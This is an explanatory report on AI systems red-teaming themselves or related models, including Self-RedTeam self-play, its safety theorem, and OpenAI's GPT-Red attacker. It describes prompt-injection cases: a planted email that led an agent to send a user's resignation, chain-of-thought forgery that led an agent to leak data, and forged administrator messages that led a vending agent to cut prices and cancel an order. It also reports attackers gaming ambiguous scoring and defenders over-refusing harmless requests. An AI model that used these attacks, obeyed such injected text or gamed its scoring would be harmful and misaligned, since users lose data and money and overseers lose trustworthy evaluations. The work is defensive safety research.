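# AI systems that red-team themselves: what the tests can and cannot show

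## What it means for an AI system to red-team itself

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures before others do. People did this work for decades, but AI developers now give much of it to language models, often ones closely related to the model being tested. In an early experiment at DeepMind, described in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, the opening of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and had it write the questions. A chatbot answered them, and a smaller model that the researchers had trained to recognise offensive language scored each answer. It classed 18,444 of the half a million answers as offensive, a rate of 3.7%.

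The chatbot was also Gopher, with the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine what it does) plus a written introduction that set it up as a conversation partner. The scoring model was a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Gopher, so one model family wrote the questions, answered them and graded the answers.

### Roles and terms

The question-writer in that experiment was the *attacker*, the person or model that writes inputs meant to make a system fail. The chatbot was the *defender*, the model under attack, whether developers are only testing it or also training it on the attacks. The scoring model was the *judge*, which decides whether an attack succeeded. A judge can also be a person or a few lines of code, such as a function Perez and colleagues mention that checks whether a reply contains a social security number.

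Most of the attacks in this literature are jailbreaks or prompt injections. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. The glossary of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes it as an attack by the system's own user. A *prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow instructions that lack the authority to direct it. This weakness arises because applications combine untrusted text with instructions from a more trusted party, such as the application's designer, and the model reads both. An injection is direct when the user types it, and indirect when it is in a web page, email or file that the model reads.

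Indirect injection matters most for agents, which are models that use software to take actions as well as answer questions. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a case that the company's automated attacker found in tests of its browser agent. The attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated its contents as instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

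A *threat model* states who attacks, what they want, what they can see and change, and what counts as success. For jailbreaks, *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) represents it as a triple (s, D, C), where s is the criterion that separates an undesirable response from an acceptable one, D is a distribution over the harmful requests of interest, and C is the set of conditions, such as the attacker's resources and information. A real test approximates s with a judge, often badly, and D with a finite list of prompts. For example, OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to find prompt injections. Under its threat model, GPT-Red can alter a single tool response or a few unprivileged files, typically sees the user's latest message, and gets a limited number of tries against the defender (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*).

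The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the judge classifies the attack as successful. Chouldechova and colleagues define it as a fraction of attacks, while Wallace and colleagues count the scenarios in which at least one attack succeeds. The two measures can differ greatly. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, the rate is 1% per attempt but 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, per scenario when each scenario allows 100 attempts.

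### How closely attacker and defender are related

In the arrangement closest to literal self-red-teaming, the same weights serve as both attacker and defender. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents Self-RedTeam, a training method in which a model rewrites a request as an attack and then, under different instructions, answers it. A separate model scores the results. Training in which an attacker and defender improve by competing with each other is called *self-play*. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in which an outside judge grades each answer from 1, for a refusal or safe redirection, to 5, for full compliance with the prohibited request. The attacker's reward rises with the grade.

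Other researchers keep one base model but train separate weights for each role. In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) freeze a Qwen2.5 model and train two adapters (small sets of additional weights), one for attacking and one for defending. Training the attacker therefore doesn't change the defender's weights.

The attacker and defender can also be separate models from the same developer, as when GPT-Red attacks OpenAI's GPT-5-series models. The two have different weights but presumably share much of their training data and methods.

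Finally, the models can come from different developers. In *Disentangling Intent from Role* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3-Max attacks Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and a safety classifier called WildGuard judges the result. Qwen3-Max also attacks a Qwen2.5 model, so the experiments include both a pairing across developers and a pairing within the Qwen line.

People loosely say "the model attacks itself" for all of these arrangements except the pairing of models from different developers. For example, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) write in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* of language models "prompted or fine tuned to red-team themselves", which covers both a model prompted to attack and a copy with further training. A more careful term for an attacker built from the defender's weights, base model or model line is a *related attacker*. An *outside attacker* is a human or a model from another developer's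 line. Judges can also be related or unrelated to the defender. The Gopher study used a judge from the defender's own family, but a related attacker can also be paired with an unrelated judge.

### History to 2024

Feffer and colleagues trace the formal use of the term "red team" to the 1960s, when the US military used a "red team" to model the Soviet Union's behaviour and a "blue team" to model its own side. Computer security took up the idea, and AI companies followed, at first with human testers. OpenAI brought in outside experts to test its image generator DALL·E 2 in early 2022, according to its paper *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024). At Anthropic, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues compared models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Models trained with human feedback became harder to attack successfully as they grew,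 while the three other types of model they tried showed no trend with size. Anthropic released 38,961 of the attacks. One weakness of the exercise, Feffer and colleagues point out, is that some testers were short of time and kept returning to topics where harmful answers came easily. They also found little agreement among developers on what red teaming should include, even though the 2023 US executive order on AI mentions it eight times.

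The Gopher study, published the same year as Anthropic's, ran into a problem in its later experiments that has been seen in automated attackers ever since. Perez and colleagues trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever outputs earn a high score. In one version, the chatbot then gave offensive answers more than 40% of the time, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible" because the attacker asked about little except what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. Researchers call this narrowing *mode collapse*. The human-written questions used for comparison were also more often offensive themselves (36%, against 2.3% for a model without this training), and Perez and colleagues concluded that people and models were finding different failures.

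At OpenAI, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) addressed the narrowing of attacks in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* by splitting the task in two. They first assembled a large and varied set of attack goals, partly by asking a language model for them, and gave each goal its own test of success. Then they trained an attacker to pursue those goals over repeated tries, with one reward for succeeding and another for differing in style or tactics from its earlier tries. The separate tests also made it possible to automate indirect prompt injection, which no single judge can fully cover because an injection can aim at anything the user did not ask for, even a reply in the wrong language.

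### Why developers automated

Perez and colleagues argued for automated testing because human annotation is expensive, which limits the number and variety of tests. The other early argument was speed. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) describes experts devising attacks by hand and a model then writing hundreds or thousands of variations in a fraction of the time. Anthropic also used a loop in which one model generates attacks, developers fine-tune a model to resist them, and the process repeats.

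Agents have made the case for automated red teaming much stronger. A simple chatbot receives what its user types, while a browser agent also reads emails, attachments, calendar invites, shared documents, forum posts and web pages, many of which strangers can write to. No human team can try every combination of setting, task and place to hide an attack. Fixed collections of attacks also do not stay useful for training for long. According to Wallace and colleagues, models quickly overfit to the patterns in them and remain open to attackers who adapt. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) calls existing approaches to red teaming a bottleneck. OpenAI was presenting its own alternative, so the description is hardly neutral, but the number of settings to test has indeed grown.

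OpenAI expected in 2024 that as models improved in specialist fields, people would need more knowledge to judge whether an output was dangerous. That is a reason to automate the judge as well as the attacker, but doing so removes another point at which a person looks at the exchange.

### Finding a failure and failing to find one

A confirmed successful attack proves that a failure exists, whether the attacker was unrelated to the defender or a copy of it, and however odd its search was. But an apparent success has to be checked first. Perez and colleagues warn that a flawed classifier can flag harmless replies, which other classifiers or people then have to check. Wallace and colleagues reject attacks that break the threat model, for example by changing something that a real attacker could not reach.

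An unsuccessful search establishes much less than a successful one. It shows only that this attacker, with this budget, did not find a failure that this judge could recognise. Perez and colleagues write that if no test case draws out harmful behaviour, that is evidence of low risk "on the distribution of tested cases". If n independent questions produce no failure, the failure rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, or about six in a million for half a million questions. This bound applies only to the kind of questions that this attacker tends to write, and does not cover other kinds that a person or a different model might write.

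The Gopher figures illustrate how much a small search can mislead. An untrained attacker's questions succeeded 3.7% of the time, so a tester who tried 20 of them would have had a 47% chance of seeing no failure. The trained attacker's questions succeeded more than 40% of the time against the same chatbot, with the same judge.

It is also hard to know which failures to look for. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) compares red teaming to searching for a vaguely described needle in a haystack full of different needles, since models often fail in ways that nobody defined in advance. If attacker and defender learned from the same data in the same way, the defender may have failures, called *shared blind spots*, that the attacker is unlikely to look for or find. A larger budget may not expose them, because the attacker could use the extra attempts to repeat the same kinds of attack. When a related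 attacker finds no failures, the defender may be robust or the two may share a blind spot, and the result alone cannot show which.

### Three views of self-testing

Liu and colleagues think self-play produces the strongest tester available. As the defender learns to resist old attacks, the attacker has to find new ones, which a fixed defender would never force it to do. They also prove that if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the defender responds to every prompt in a way the reward model judges safe.

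La Malfa and colleagues dispute the value of that guarantee, because a defender that refuses everything can also satisfy it. Their main objection is that when both roles update the same shared weights, training pulls the model towards consistency with itself, and the attacker stops putting pressure on the defender.

Chouldechova and colleagues raise a doubt that would remain even if the attacker were wholly independent. An attack success rate depends on the judge, the prompts, the system's settings and the number of tries. They treat the rate as an estimate of a quantity that the threat model defines, and they accept that the estimate can be valid. But they argue that many comparisons use rates that estimate different things, or estimate them badly. A fall in the rate from one model to the next may then reflect a change in the test set-up rather than a gain in safety.

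## The case for training one model as attacker and defender

The argument for self-play starts from a limitation of the usual cycle of attacking a model and then training it to resist, in which one side is always fixed. Once the defender can resist a fixed attacker's attacks, it learns nothing about other attacks from more practice against that attacker. If the defender is fixed, an attacker in training can be rewarded thousands of times for exploiting the same weakness, which encourages mode collapse.

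In self-play, the attacker and defender both keep adapting. When one model plays both roles, they also have the same knowledge and skill, so the defender always faces an opponent of roughly its own strength. An outside attacker could fall behind as the defender improves, or start so far ahead that the defender loses every round and learns little.

Two models trained side by side would also give each other an opponent that keeps changing, so using a single model needs its own justification. Liu and colleagues argue that a second model would double the memory requirement. They also hope that a model attacking itself can "surface and correct its own blind spots" instead of fitting its defences to the habits of an external adversary. The memory argument is hard to dispute, but La Malfa and colleagues contest the one about blind spots, replying that a shared model ends up agreeing with itself.

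### How a round of Self-RedTeam works

Each round starts from a seed, a short plain request from a public collection called WildJailbreak. Half of the 26,000 seeds are harmful and half are harmless requests in a similar form. For example, one harmful seed asks for a program that deletes government files, and its harmless counterpart asks for a program that reads public ones. Half the seeds of each kind go straight to the defender, and the rest go through the attacker first:

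1. The model receives a seed and the attacker's instructions. It reasons in a private part of its output and then rewrites the seed. A harmful seed should become a stealthier request with the same intent, and a harmless seed should become a request that looks like an attack but is still harmless.
2. The same model receives the rewritten request under the defender's instructions. It does not see the attacker's reasoning, which would give the trick away.
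3. The defender also reasons privately, and then replies.
4. The safety classifier WildGuard decides whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the reply was a refusal.
5. The training program turns these labels into rewards for both roles and updates the one set of weights.

The main reward has two parts, one for a harmless reply and one for refusing exactly when the request is harmful. If each part is worth one point, the defender scores as follows.

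| Request | Reply | Harmlessness | Refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | Harmless reply that is not a refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful reply | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The attacker's score on both parts is the negative of the defender's, so this core of the game is *zero-sum*.

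The table also shows why training includes harmless seeds. A defender that refuses everything scores 2 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones, so it averages 1 when the two are equally common. A defender that refuses only the harmful requests averages 2. Without harmless seeds, both would average 2, and training would not favor the more useful one.

The attacker earns a further reward when WildGuard labels both the seed and its rewrite as harmful, or both as harmless. Without this reward, the attacker could win by changing the request into something else. Both roles also earn a reward for keeping their reasoning and answer in the right format.

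One model now has to learn from two opposed sets of scores. Reinforcement learning strengthens outputs that score above a reference level and weakens those that score below it. Suppose the attacker wins 10% of rounds, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If both roles shared a reference level, it would be 0, and training would weaken 90% of the attacker's outputs, including attacks that came close. Self-RedTeam therefore normalizes each role's scores separately, subtracting that role's average and dividing by its standard deviation. In this example the attacker's average is −0.8 and its standard deviation is 0.6, so a win counts as +3 and a loss as −0.33. For the defender, a rare loss counts as −3. Liu and colleagues found this step critical. The two roles still share the same weights, however, and *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) points out that an update that helps one role can undo an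 update the other needs.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) argues that strictly opposed rewards make the attacker's task too easy, because the attacker can succeed by making the defender produce gibberish. In the table above, gibberish in reply to a harmful request would score two points lower for the defender than a refusal. The paper's method, AdvGame, rewards the attacker for getting the defender to comply with a harmful request or deflect a harmless one, so the attacker gains little from gibberish. AdvGame also trains two separate models at the same time, so each faces an opponent that keeps changing, even though the two share no weights.

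### The safety theorem

Liu and colleagues support their method with a result about an idealised version of the game. A reward model gives each reply a score of −1 if it is unsafe and between 0 and 1 if it is safe. Write V(A, D) for the average score when an attacker with strategy A meets a defender with strategy D. The defender wants V to be high and the attacker wants it to be low. In this notation, a pair of strategies (A\*, D\*) is a *Nash equilibrium* when:

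V(A\*, D) ≤ V(A\*, D\*) ≤ V(A, D\*) for every A and D.

Theorem 1, the guarantee of safe replies at equilibrium, extends even to prompts that the attacker never sends. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some prompt x draws an unsafe reply from D\*.
2. An attacker that always sent x would hold the average score at −1. Since A\* does at least as well as any other attacker against D\*, V(A\*, D\*) must also be −1.
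3. A defender that refused every prompt would never give an unsafe reply, so it would score at least 0 against A\*.
4. The defender could therefore gain by switching to refusal, which contradicts the assumption that the pair was an equilibrium. So no such prompt exists.

The argument is short because it assumes a great deal:

- The attacker can send any prompt whatsoever.
- Each side's strategy is the best of all possible strategies against the other, rather than the best that training happened to reach.
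- The judge recognises every unsafe reply.
- A refusal scores zero. (Any score of zero or more would do.)

The developer can meet the assumption about refusals by choosing how they are scored. Judges make mistakes, and when they do, the theorem guarantees only replies that the judge rates as safe. The other two assumptions require an attacker far stronger than any that training produces.

Self-RedTeam's attacker has to rewrite the seed prompt it receives, keep the seed's intent and fit everything into one message. A penalty in the training objective also discourages it from moving far from the original model's way of writing. Some attackers also refuse to write attacks. When Liu and colleagues sampled rewrites from Llama-3.1-8B, 25% were refusals, against about 0.1% or less for the Qwen models. They attribute this to the Llama model's known tendency to refuse too much, which carried over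 into the attacking role.

There is also direct evidence that the attacker does not find a best response. Late in training, nearly 100% of the defender's replies in the game were harmless, but existing jailbreaks from WildJailbreak succeeded against the finished models between 21% and 54% of the time. An attacker playing a best response would have found prompts at least as damaging.

The proof has another gap because it assumes the defender's reply to each prompt is fixed, while language models normally generate text partly at random. A defender might answer some prompt unsafely 1% of the time and score 0.5 otherwise, for an average of 0.485 on that prompt. If the attacker already has another prompt that holds the defender to 0, it can't gain by switching, so the fault doesn't lower the defender's score. The pair can then be at a Nash equilibrium despite the unsafe replies. *MAGIC* (2026)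 closes this gap with a stricter kind of equilibrium, which requires the defender to respond as well as possible to every prompt, whether or not the attacker ever sends it. Every reply that the defender has any chance of giving is then safe. This equilibrium is even harder to achieve through training, since a defender gets no practice on prompts it never receives.

La Malfa and colleagues object that refusing everything can also satisfy the theorem. If the attacker sends only a harmful prompt for which refusal is the best possible reply, a defender that refuses everything scores 0 and cannot improve. The attacker cannot lower the score either, so this too is an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues address this by interpreting their extra rewards as constraints on the game, requiring that the attacker still be able to produce harmless prompts and that the defender not refuse them. They say explicitly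 that the theorem describes an equilibrium but does not guarantee that training will reach one. The theorem is best understood as a reason to expect self-play to make models safer, but the evidence that it does has to come from experiments.

### What the experiments found

Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters: three sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1-8B, and a version of that Llama model with its safety training removed. They tested the models on 14 benchmarks, 11 with fixed prompts and three with attacks that adapt to the defender. On the nine measures of how well a model refuses harmful requests, the average relative improvement ranged from 33% for the smallest Qwen model to 45% for the ordinary Llama model.

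The headline result, a fall of up to 95% in attack success, matches Llama's figure for plain harmful requests without jailbreaks. The success rate for these requests fell from 6.3% to 0.3%, so the model was already refusing most of them before self-play. Attacks succeeded much more often in harder tests. The table gives attack success rates in per cent before and after training.

| Model | WildJailbreak | PAIR | AutoDAN | X-Teaming |
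|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6 → 53.9 | 29.7 → 14.8 | 51.8 → 45.2 | 88 → 62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 → 48.9 | 30.5 → 18.5 | 55.5 → 33.6 | 88 → 80 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2 → 37.2 | 21.8 → 10.8 | 17.0 → 10.5 | 76 → 66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 → 21.4 | – | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety training removed | 99.1 → 24.0 | – | – | – |

The WildJailbreak column covers a fixed list of jailbreaks. In PAIR, a language model revises a single prompt in response to each reply, and AutoDAN evolves prompts by selection and mutation. X-Teaming spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation. OpenAI's GPT-4o plans the attack, and a larger Qwen model carries it out.

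X-Teaming produced the weakest result. The 7-billion-parameter model's rate fell only from 88% to 80%, a difference of about four of the 50 harmful behaviours tested. Self-RedTeam's attacker gets one message per round, so the defender never practises against an attack that unfolds over a conversation. That may explain the small gain, which is what we would expect if self-play protects mainly against the attacks its own attacker can make.

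To test whether it helps to have an attacker that changes during training, Liu and colleagues also trained defenders on a fixed set of prompts. Self-play was clearly better when neither method was combined with other training. On Qwen2.5-7B, it did better on all nine refusal measures, and WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 32% of the time, against 59% for the fixed-prompt defender. But both methods made the model worse at conversation. On AlpacaEval 2, which tests instruction following, Qwen2.5-7B's win rate against a GPT-4-class model fell from 33% to about 21% with self-play and 23% with fixed prompts.

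The recommended version of Self-RedTeam fixes this by mixing in ordinary examples of helpful answers, but much of the advantage then disappears. Self-play still won on seven of the nine measures for the 14-billion-parameter model. For Qwen2.5-7B it won on three, tied on one and lost on five, and for Llama-3.1-8B it won on two, tied on one and lost on six. Most of the losses were under one percentage point, so they were close to ties. The clearest remaining gains were on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the seeds. Self-play also had 50% more training samples, because the attacker's rewrites add to the original prompts, and this could explain some of its lead.

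Other defences illustrate the trade-off between safety and usefulness. LLM-LAT cut the success rate of HarmBench jailbreaks against Llama-3.1-8B to 2.3%, compared with 13.8% for Self-RedTeam. But the model trained with LLM-LAT answered only 0.4% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a benchmark of innocent questions that sound dangerous, while the one trained with Self-RedTeam answered 95%. CircuitBreaker was more competitive on Llama, where 10.5% of HarmBench jailbreaks succeeded and the model answered 94% of XSTest requests, but it had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-7B.

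### Does a moving defender keep attacks varied?

The case for self-play depends on the attacker continuing to find new attacks. Liu and colleagues found that their self-play attacker's attacks were 17.8% more varied in meaning than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. They had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each into 35 known tactics. The attacker trained against a fixed defender wrapped the request in a detailed story 86% of the time, while no tactic accounted for more than 30% of the self-play attacks. The effective number of tactics, which counts a rarely used tactic as less than one, was 4.6 with self-play and 1.9 without.

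Self-play seems to have mainly preserved variety, adding little. The self-play attacker's variety was only about 4% higher than that of an untrained attacker, so most of the 17.8% difference probably reflects how badly the other attacker narrowed. A repertoire of 4.6 effective tactics out of 35 is still small.

In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) looked for the cause of the narrowing using two separate models, a Qwen2.5 attacker and a defender from Microsoft's Phi line. Tava measured variety as the average distance in meaning between attacks written for the same harmful request. After 12 rounds of attacker training, the attacker kept 89% of its original variety if the defender was also learning, but only 50% if the defender was fixed. This supports the claim about fixed defenders, though there was only one run of each kind. It also suggests that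 the benefit comes from the defender's learning and does not require shared weights.

Training against a defender that keeps learning only delayed the loss of variety, however. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) examined three earlier runs in which both models were learning, and the variety of attacks fell in those too. Tava traces the problem to a reward that counts only success. Attacks that resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than attacks that resembled earlier failures, and this advantage remained after the defender was updated. An attacker rewarded only for success will therefore keep drifting towards attacks that have already worked. If that is right, self-play needs a separate reward for variety, like the one Beutel and colleagues used, as well as a defender that keeps learning.

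Self-play without the private reasoning produced the least varied attacks of the methods that Liu and colleagues compared. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the reasoning also made the defender far too cautious. It answered only 53% of harmless requests designed to look like attacks, compared with 94% for the full method.

### Two variants

Safety Self-Play, the method in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, adds a memory of goals for which the attacker failed to find a working jailbreak and attacks that the defender failed to resist. Training returns to these cases, favouring those with low rewards and few revisits, and drops a case once the model handles it well. In tests on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, six kinds of attack succeeded between 32% and 96% of the time with no defence and between 1% and 9% after training. The attacker also worked on other developers' models, with success rates of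 59% on GPT-4o and 31.5% on Claude 3.5. Its attacks were about as varied as those of a rival method that explicitly rewards variety.

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* also offers rare evidence for sharing weights. When the researchers removed the unified model and kept the rest of the method, the six attacks had an average success rate of 6.2% on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 2.0% for the full method. The other three models showed the same pattern. The comparison deserves some caution because it has no error ranges, and because one of the full method's results for the Vicuna model is 5.1% in the main table but 10.1% in the table for this comparison.

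Safety Self-Play trains only on harmful goals and gives refusals the best possible score, so a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything. The trained models did not go that far. They refused 24% to 25% of safe prompts on an over-refusal benchmark, compared with 28% to 36% for four other defences. Without a figure for the original models, it is unclear how much caution the training added. The researchers also acknowledge that the variety of attacks still depends on the initial goals and is limited by the base model's creativity, which is a significant limitation for a method meant to expose the model's own weaknesses.

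*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, August 2026) treats self-attack as a form of self-knowledge. It proposes giving a model one of its rules and asking it for a prompt that would make it break that rule. The developer then runs the prompt on the same model. The answer scores 0 if the model breaks the rule and −1 if it does not, so the model gets the better score only by predicting its own behaviour correctly. The developer can then train the model to refuse the successful prompts.

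Pres and colleagues expect the two kinds of training to help each other, because a model that can identify its failures provides material for correcting them. They also warn that this family of objectives can produce overly conservative models, and recommend combining it with ordinary helpfulness training. They have not tested the self-attack proposal. The main unknown is whether a model can learn to predict failures it would not have found by trial and error, since that would distinguish the method from existing attackers.

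## The case at full scale: GPT-Red and Anvil

Liu and colleagues trained models of up to 14 billion parameters, and their attacker sent single messages to a chatbot. GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, applies a similar idea to agents that browse the web, read email and write code. It is the strongest evidence so far that a related attacker can find serious failures in the most capable models. To build GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, to attack, with about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a production GPT-5 model. They say no published safety training run has been larger.

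GPT-Red is a separate model from its defenders. It trained alongside a varied group of OpenAI models, up to and including GPT-5.5. The defenders learned to resist its attacks while GPT-Red learned to write better ones. After GPT-Red finished training, OpenAI used it to write attacks for training GPT-5.6. The results therefore bear on whether attackers and defenders should train against each other, but not on whether one set of weights should play both roles.

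### One round of training

To build most of the scenarios, OpenAI took tasks it already used to train its models and gave the attacker control of a small part of each. The defender might be researching a question on the web, checking a calendar or fixing a bug in a code repository. For an indirect prompt injection, Wallace and colleagues describe a round that goes as follows:

1. The training program picks a scenario, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and one of the defenders.
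2. It picks the one place where the attack may go, such as the body of an email or a region of a web page. It also gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the agent to send private (simulated) data to an outside address. GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original content of the place it can change.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack and tries it out. A tool inserts the draft, runs the defender and returns the result, which can include everything the defender did, the probabilities it assigned to its own words, and comments from judge models. GPT-Red can then revise the draft and try again, up to a limit.
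4. GPT-Red submits its final attack, and the training program discards the trial runs.
5. Programs and language models check that the attack stays within the threat model. For example, a fake tool response may have to follow the tool's usual format or stay below a certain length. An invalid attack earns nothing.
6. The training program inserts the attack, and the defender carries on with its task from that point.
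7. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for ignoring the attack and completing the user's task. Reinforcement learning then updates both models.

The defender's reward discourages excessive caution because it depends on completing the user's task as well as resisting the attack. An agent that stopped work whenever it saw a suspicious email would resist the attack but leave the task unfinished. Self-RedTeam needs a supply of harmless requests to discourage blanket refusal, whereas here the user's task discourages it in every round. This version of the game is not zero-sum, because both sides lose if the defender ignores the attack but fails the task.

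Other kinds of attack need different scoring. In a direct injection, a high-priority message contains a rule for the defender, such as never to reveal a PIN, and the attacker controls a lower-priority message. A program can check whether the defender broke the rule, although some attackers learned to win by exploiting ambiguities in the scoring. For jailbreaks, a rubric measures how close the reply comes to the most harmful answer possible. Wallace and colleagues reject jailbreaks that already contain the harmful material and only ask for it in another form, such as a translation, because the attacker would learn nothing new from the reply. They also reject attacks that don't resemble a plausible conversation.

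In scenarios where the attack must be an image, GPT-Red can use an image generator. In one case, it forged a receipt from the coffee shop in the scenario and included a malicious web address on it.

The trial runs in step 3 make an attacker much stronger. In a separate experiment, Wallace and colleagues gave an attacker a fixed number of queries to a GPT-5-series defender. The attacker was a *helpful-only model*, one that follows instructions and has not been trained to refuse harmful ones. It could either use the queries for independent attacks or make them one after another and learn from each reply. It succeeded in more scenarios when it learned from the replies, especially when it had many queries. GPT-Red itself learned to search systematically. In one example, it worked out a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing down the possibilities.

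Real attackers usually have less information than GPT-Red. Someone who plants an injection on a web page can practise on a public model, but would not normally see a stranger's agent at work or the probabilities it assigns to its words. The extra information makes GPT-Red better at finding failures for OpenAI to fix, but it also makes GPT-Red's success rates a poorer guide to how often outsiders would succeed.

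### What OpenAI learned about self-play

Wallace and colleagues studied self-play in smaller experiments on direct prompt injections, with a helpful-only attacker and one of the smaller GPT-5-series models as defender. The attacker's success rate repeatedly fell when the defender learned to resist an approach and recovered when the attacker found another. Crude attacks, such as fake system messages, appeared early in training, and more elaborate ones appeared only later.

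They also compared defenders trained against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model that wrote attacks without trying them out, a fixed model that could make trial queries, and a model that learned through self-play. The defenders trained by self-play improved fastest and became the most robust on tests outside the training set. This supports Liu and colleagues' finding that a changing attacker is better than a fixed set of prompts. It does not show whether the advantage survives ordinary helpfulness training, which removed much of it for Self-RedTeam.

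In self-play, the attacker can forget old tricks as it learns new ones, so that neither side makes lasting progress. To check for this, Wallace and colleagues saved versions of the attacker and defender during training and matched them against each other. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones, whichever version of the defender they faced. Attackers trained against a fixed defender improved mainly against that defender, did worse against others, and were more prone to mode collapse.

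However, self-play with a single defender also often led to mode collapse. This fits Tava's finding that a learning defender delays the narrowing of attacks but doesn't prevent it. To counter this, OpenAI used many defenders, including some that were highly robust to different kinds of attack. If no single attack beats all of them, the attacker has to look for each defender's weaknesses.

Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed defenders. Attacks that succeeded against one defender did not always work on the other eight. Since the defenders did not learn during training, the attacks probably differed because the defenders had different weaknesses. This suggests that a developer can get some variety in attacks by adding opponents, as well as by letting one opponent learn.

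The evidence on variety is still incomplete. Wallace and colleagues rely on reading examples to support the claim that GPT-Red also varies its attacks within a single scenario, whereas Liu and colleagues and Tava measured the variety of their attackers. The defenders in the main training run also all came from OpenAI, so they may share weaknesses that the attacker never finds, however many defenders there are.

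### An attack that imitates the defender's reasoning

GPT-Red's most striking attack exploits the notes that reasoning models write to themselves before acting, known as a *chain of thought*. GPT-Red learned to plant text that looks like part of those notes, so that the defender mistakes an outside instruction for a conclusion it has already reached. In MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), the OpenAI researcher Chris Choquette-Choo compares this to telling someone that 1+1=3 and that they have already verified it. In one test, a search result planted this way led the defender to send simulated user data to an external address.

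In one test, Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of such attacks, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

Outside researchers independently found a very similar attack, which they called chain-of-thought forgery. It was part of a winning entry in a red-teaming contest that OpenAI launched in August 2025 for its open model gpt-oss-20b. When MIT Technology Review asked about this, OpenAI claimed that GPT-Red had found its version before the outsiders first mentioned theirs in a blog post. OpenAI has since updated its paper, which acknowledges that Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell also discovered the attack (*Prompt injection as role confusion*, 2026).

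Whoever found the attack first, the episode counts in favour of related attackers. GPT-Red found a serious and unfamiliar type of failure in its own model line, and OpenAI then trained later models to resist it. Being related to the defender may have helped, since GPT-Red's reasoning presumably resembles the reasoning it had to imitate. But the outsiders found the attack too, so it is not a failure that only a related attacker would discover.

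### GPT-Red compared with human attackers

To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI reused scenarios from a public contest in late 2025, in which human red-teamers had attacked AI agents with indirect prompt injections. The researchers removed each human attack and had GPT-Red write a new one against GPT-5.1. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work by Wallace and colleagues, GPT-Red's attacks succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans.

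Much of this gap comes from being able to query the defender. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans, even with no special training as an attacker and no trial runs. It did considerably better when allowed trial runs. GPT-Red did better still when both had the same number of runs, and it also tended to use more runs.

Whether the comparison is fair therefore depends on how many tries the contestants had and what they saw after each one, and the description of the experiment does not specify either. The number of tries alone could make a large difference. An attacker with an independent 13% chance of success on each try would have about an 84% chance of succeeding at least once in 13 tries. Extra tries would help less than this in practice, because some scenarios are much harder than others, but a lead of 71 percentage points is still hard to interpret without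 knowing the conditions on both sides.

Another experiment shows more clearly what the training added, because both attackers had the same tools. GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 each made three runs through ten data-theft scenarios against a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini. They made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks on the harder ones. Ten scenarios is a small sample, but the difference can't be due to query access.

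GPT-Red also succeeded against a live agent from another company, Andon Labs, which assesses how well AI agents do practical jobs. The agent runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, where it talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. It used forged information to make a message look as if it came from a trusted administrator. This is only one case, but it shows that an attack developed in simulation can work on a real system whose details the attacker does not fully know.

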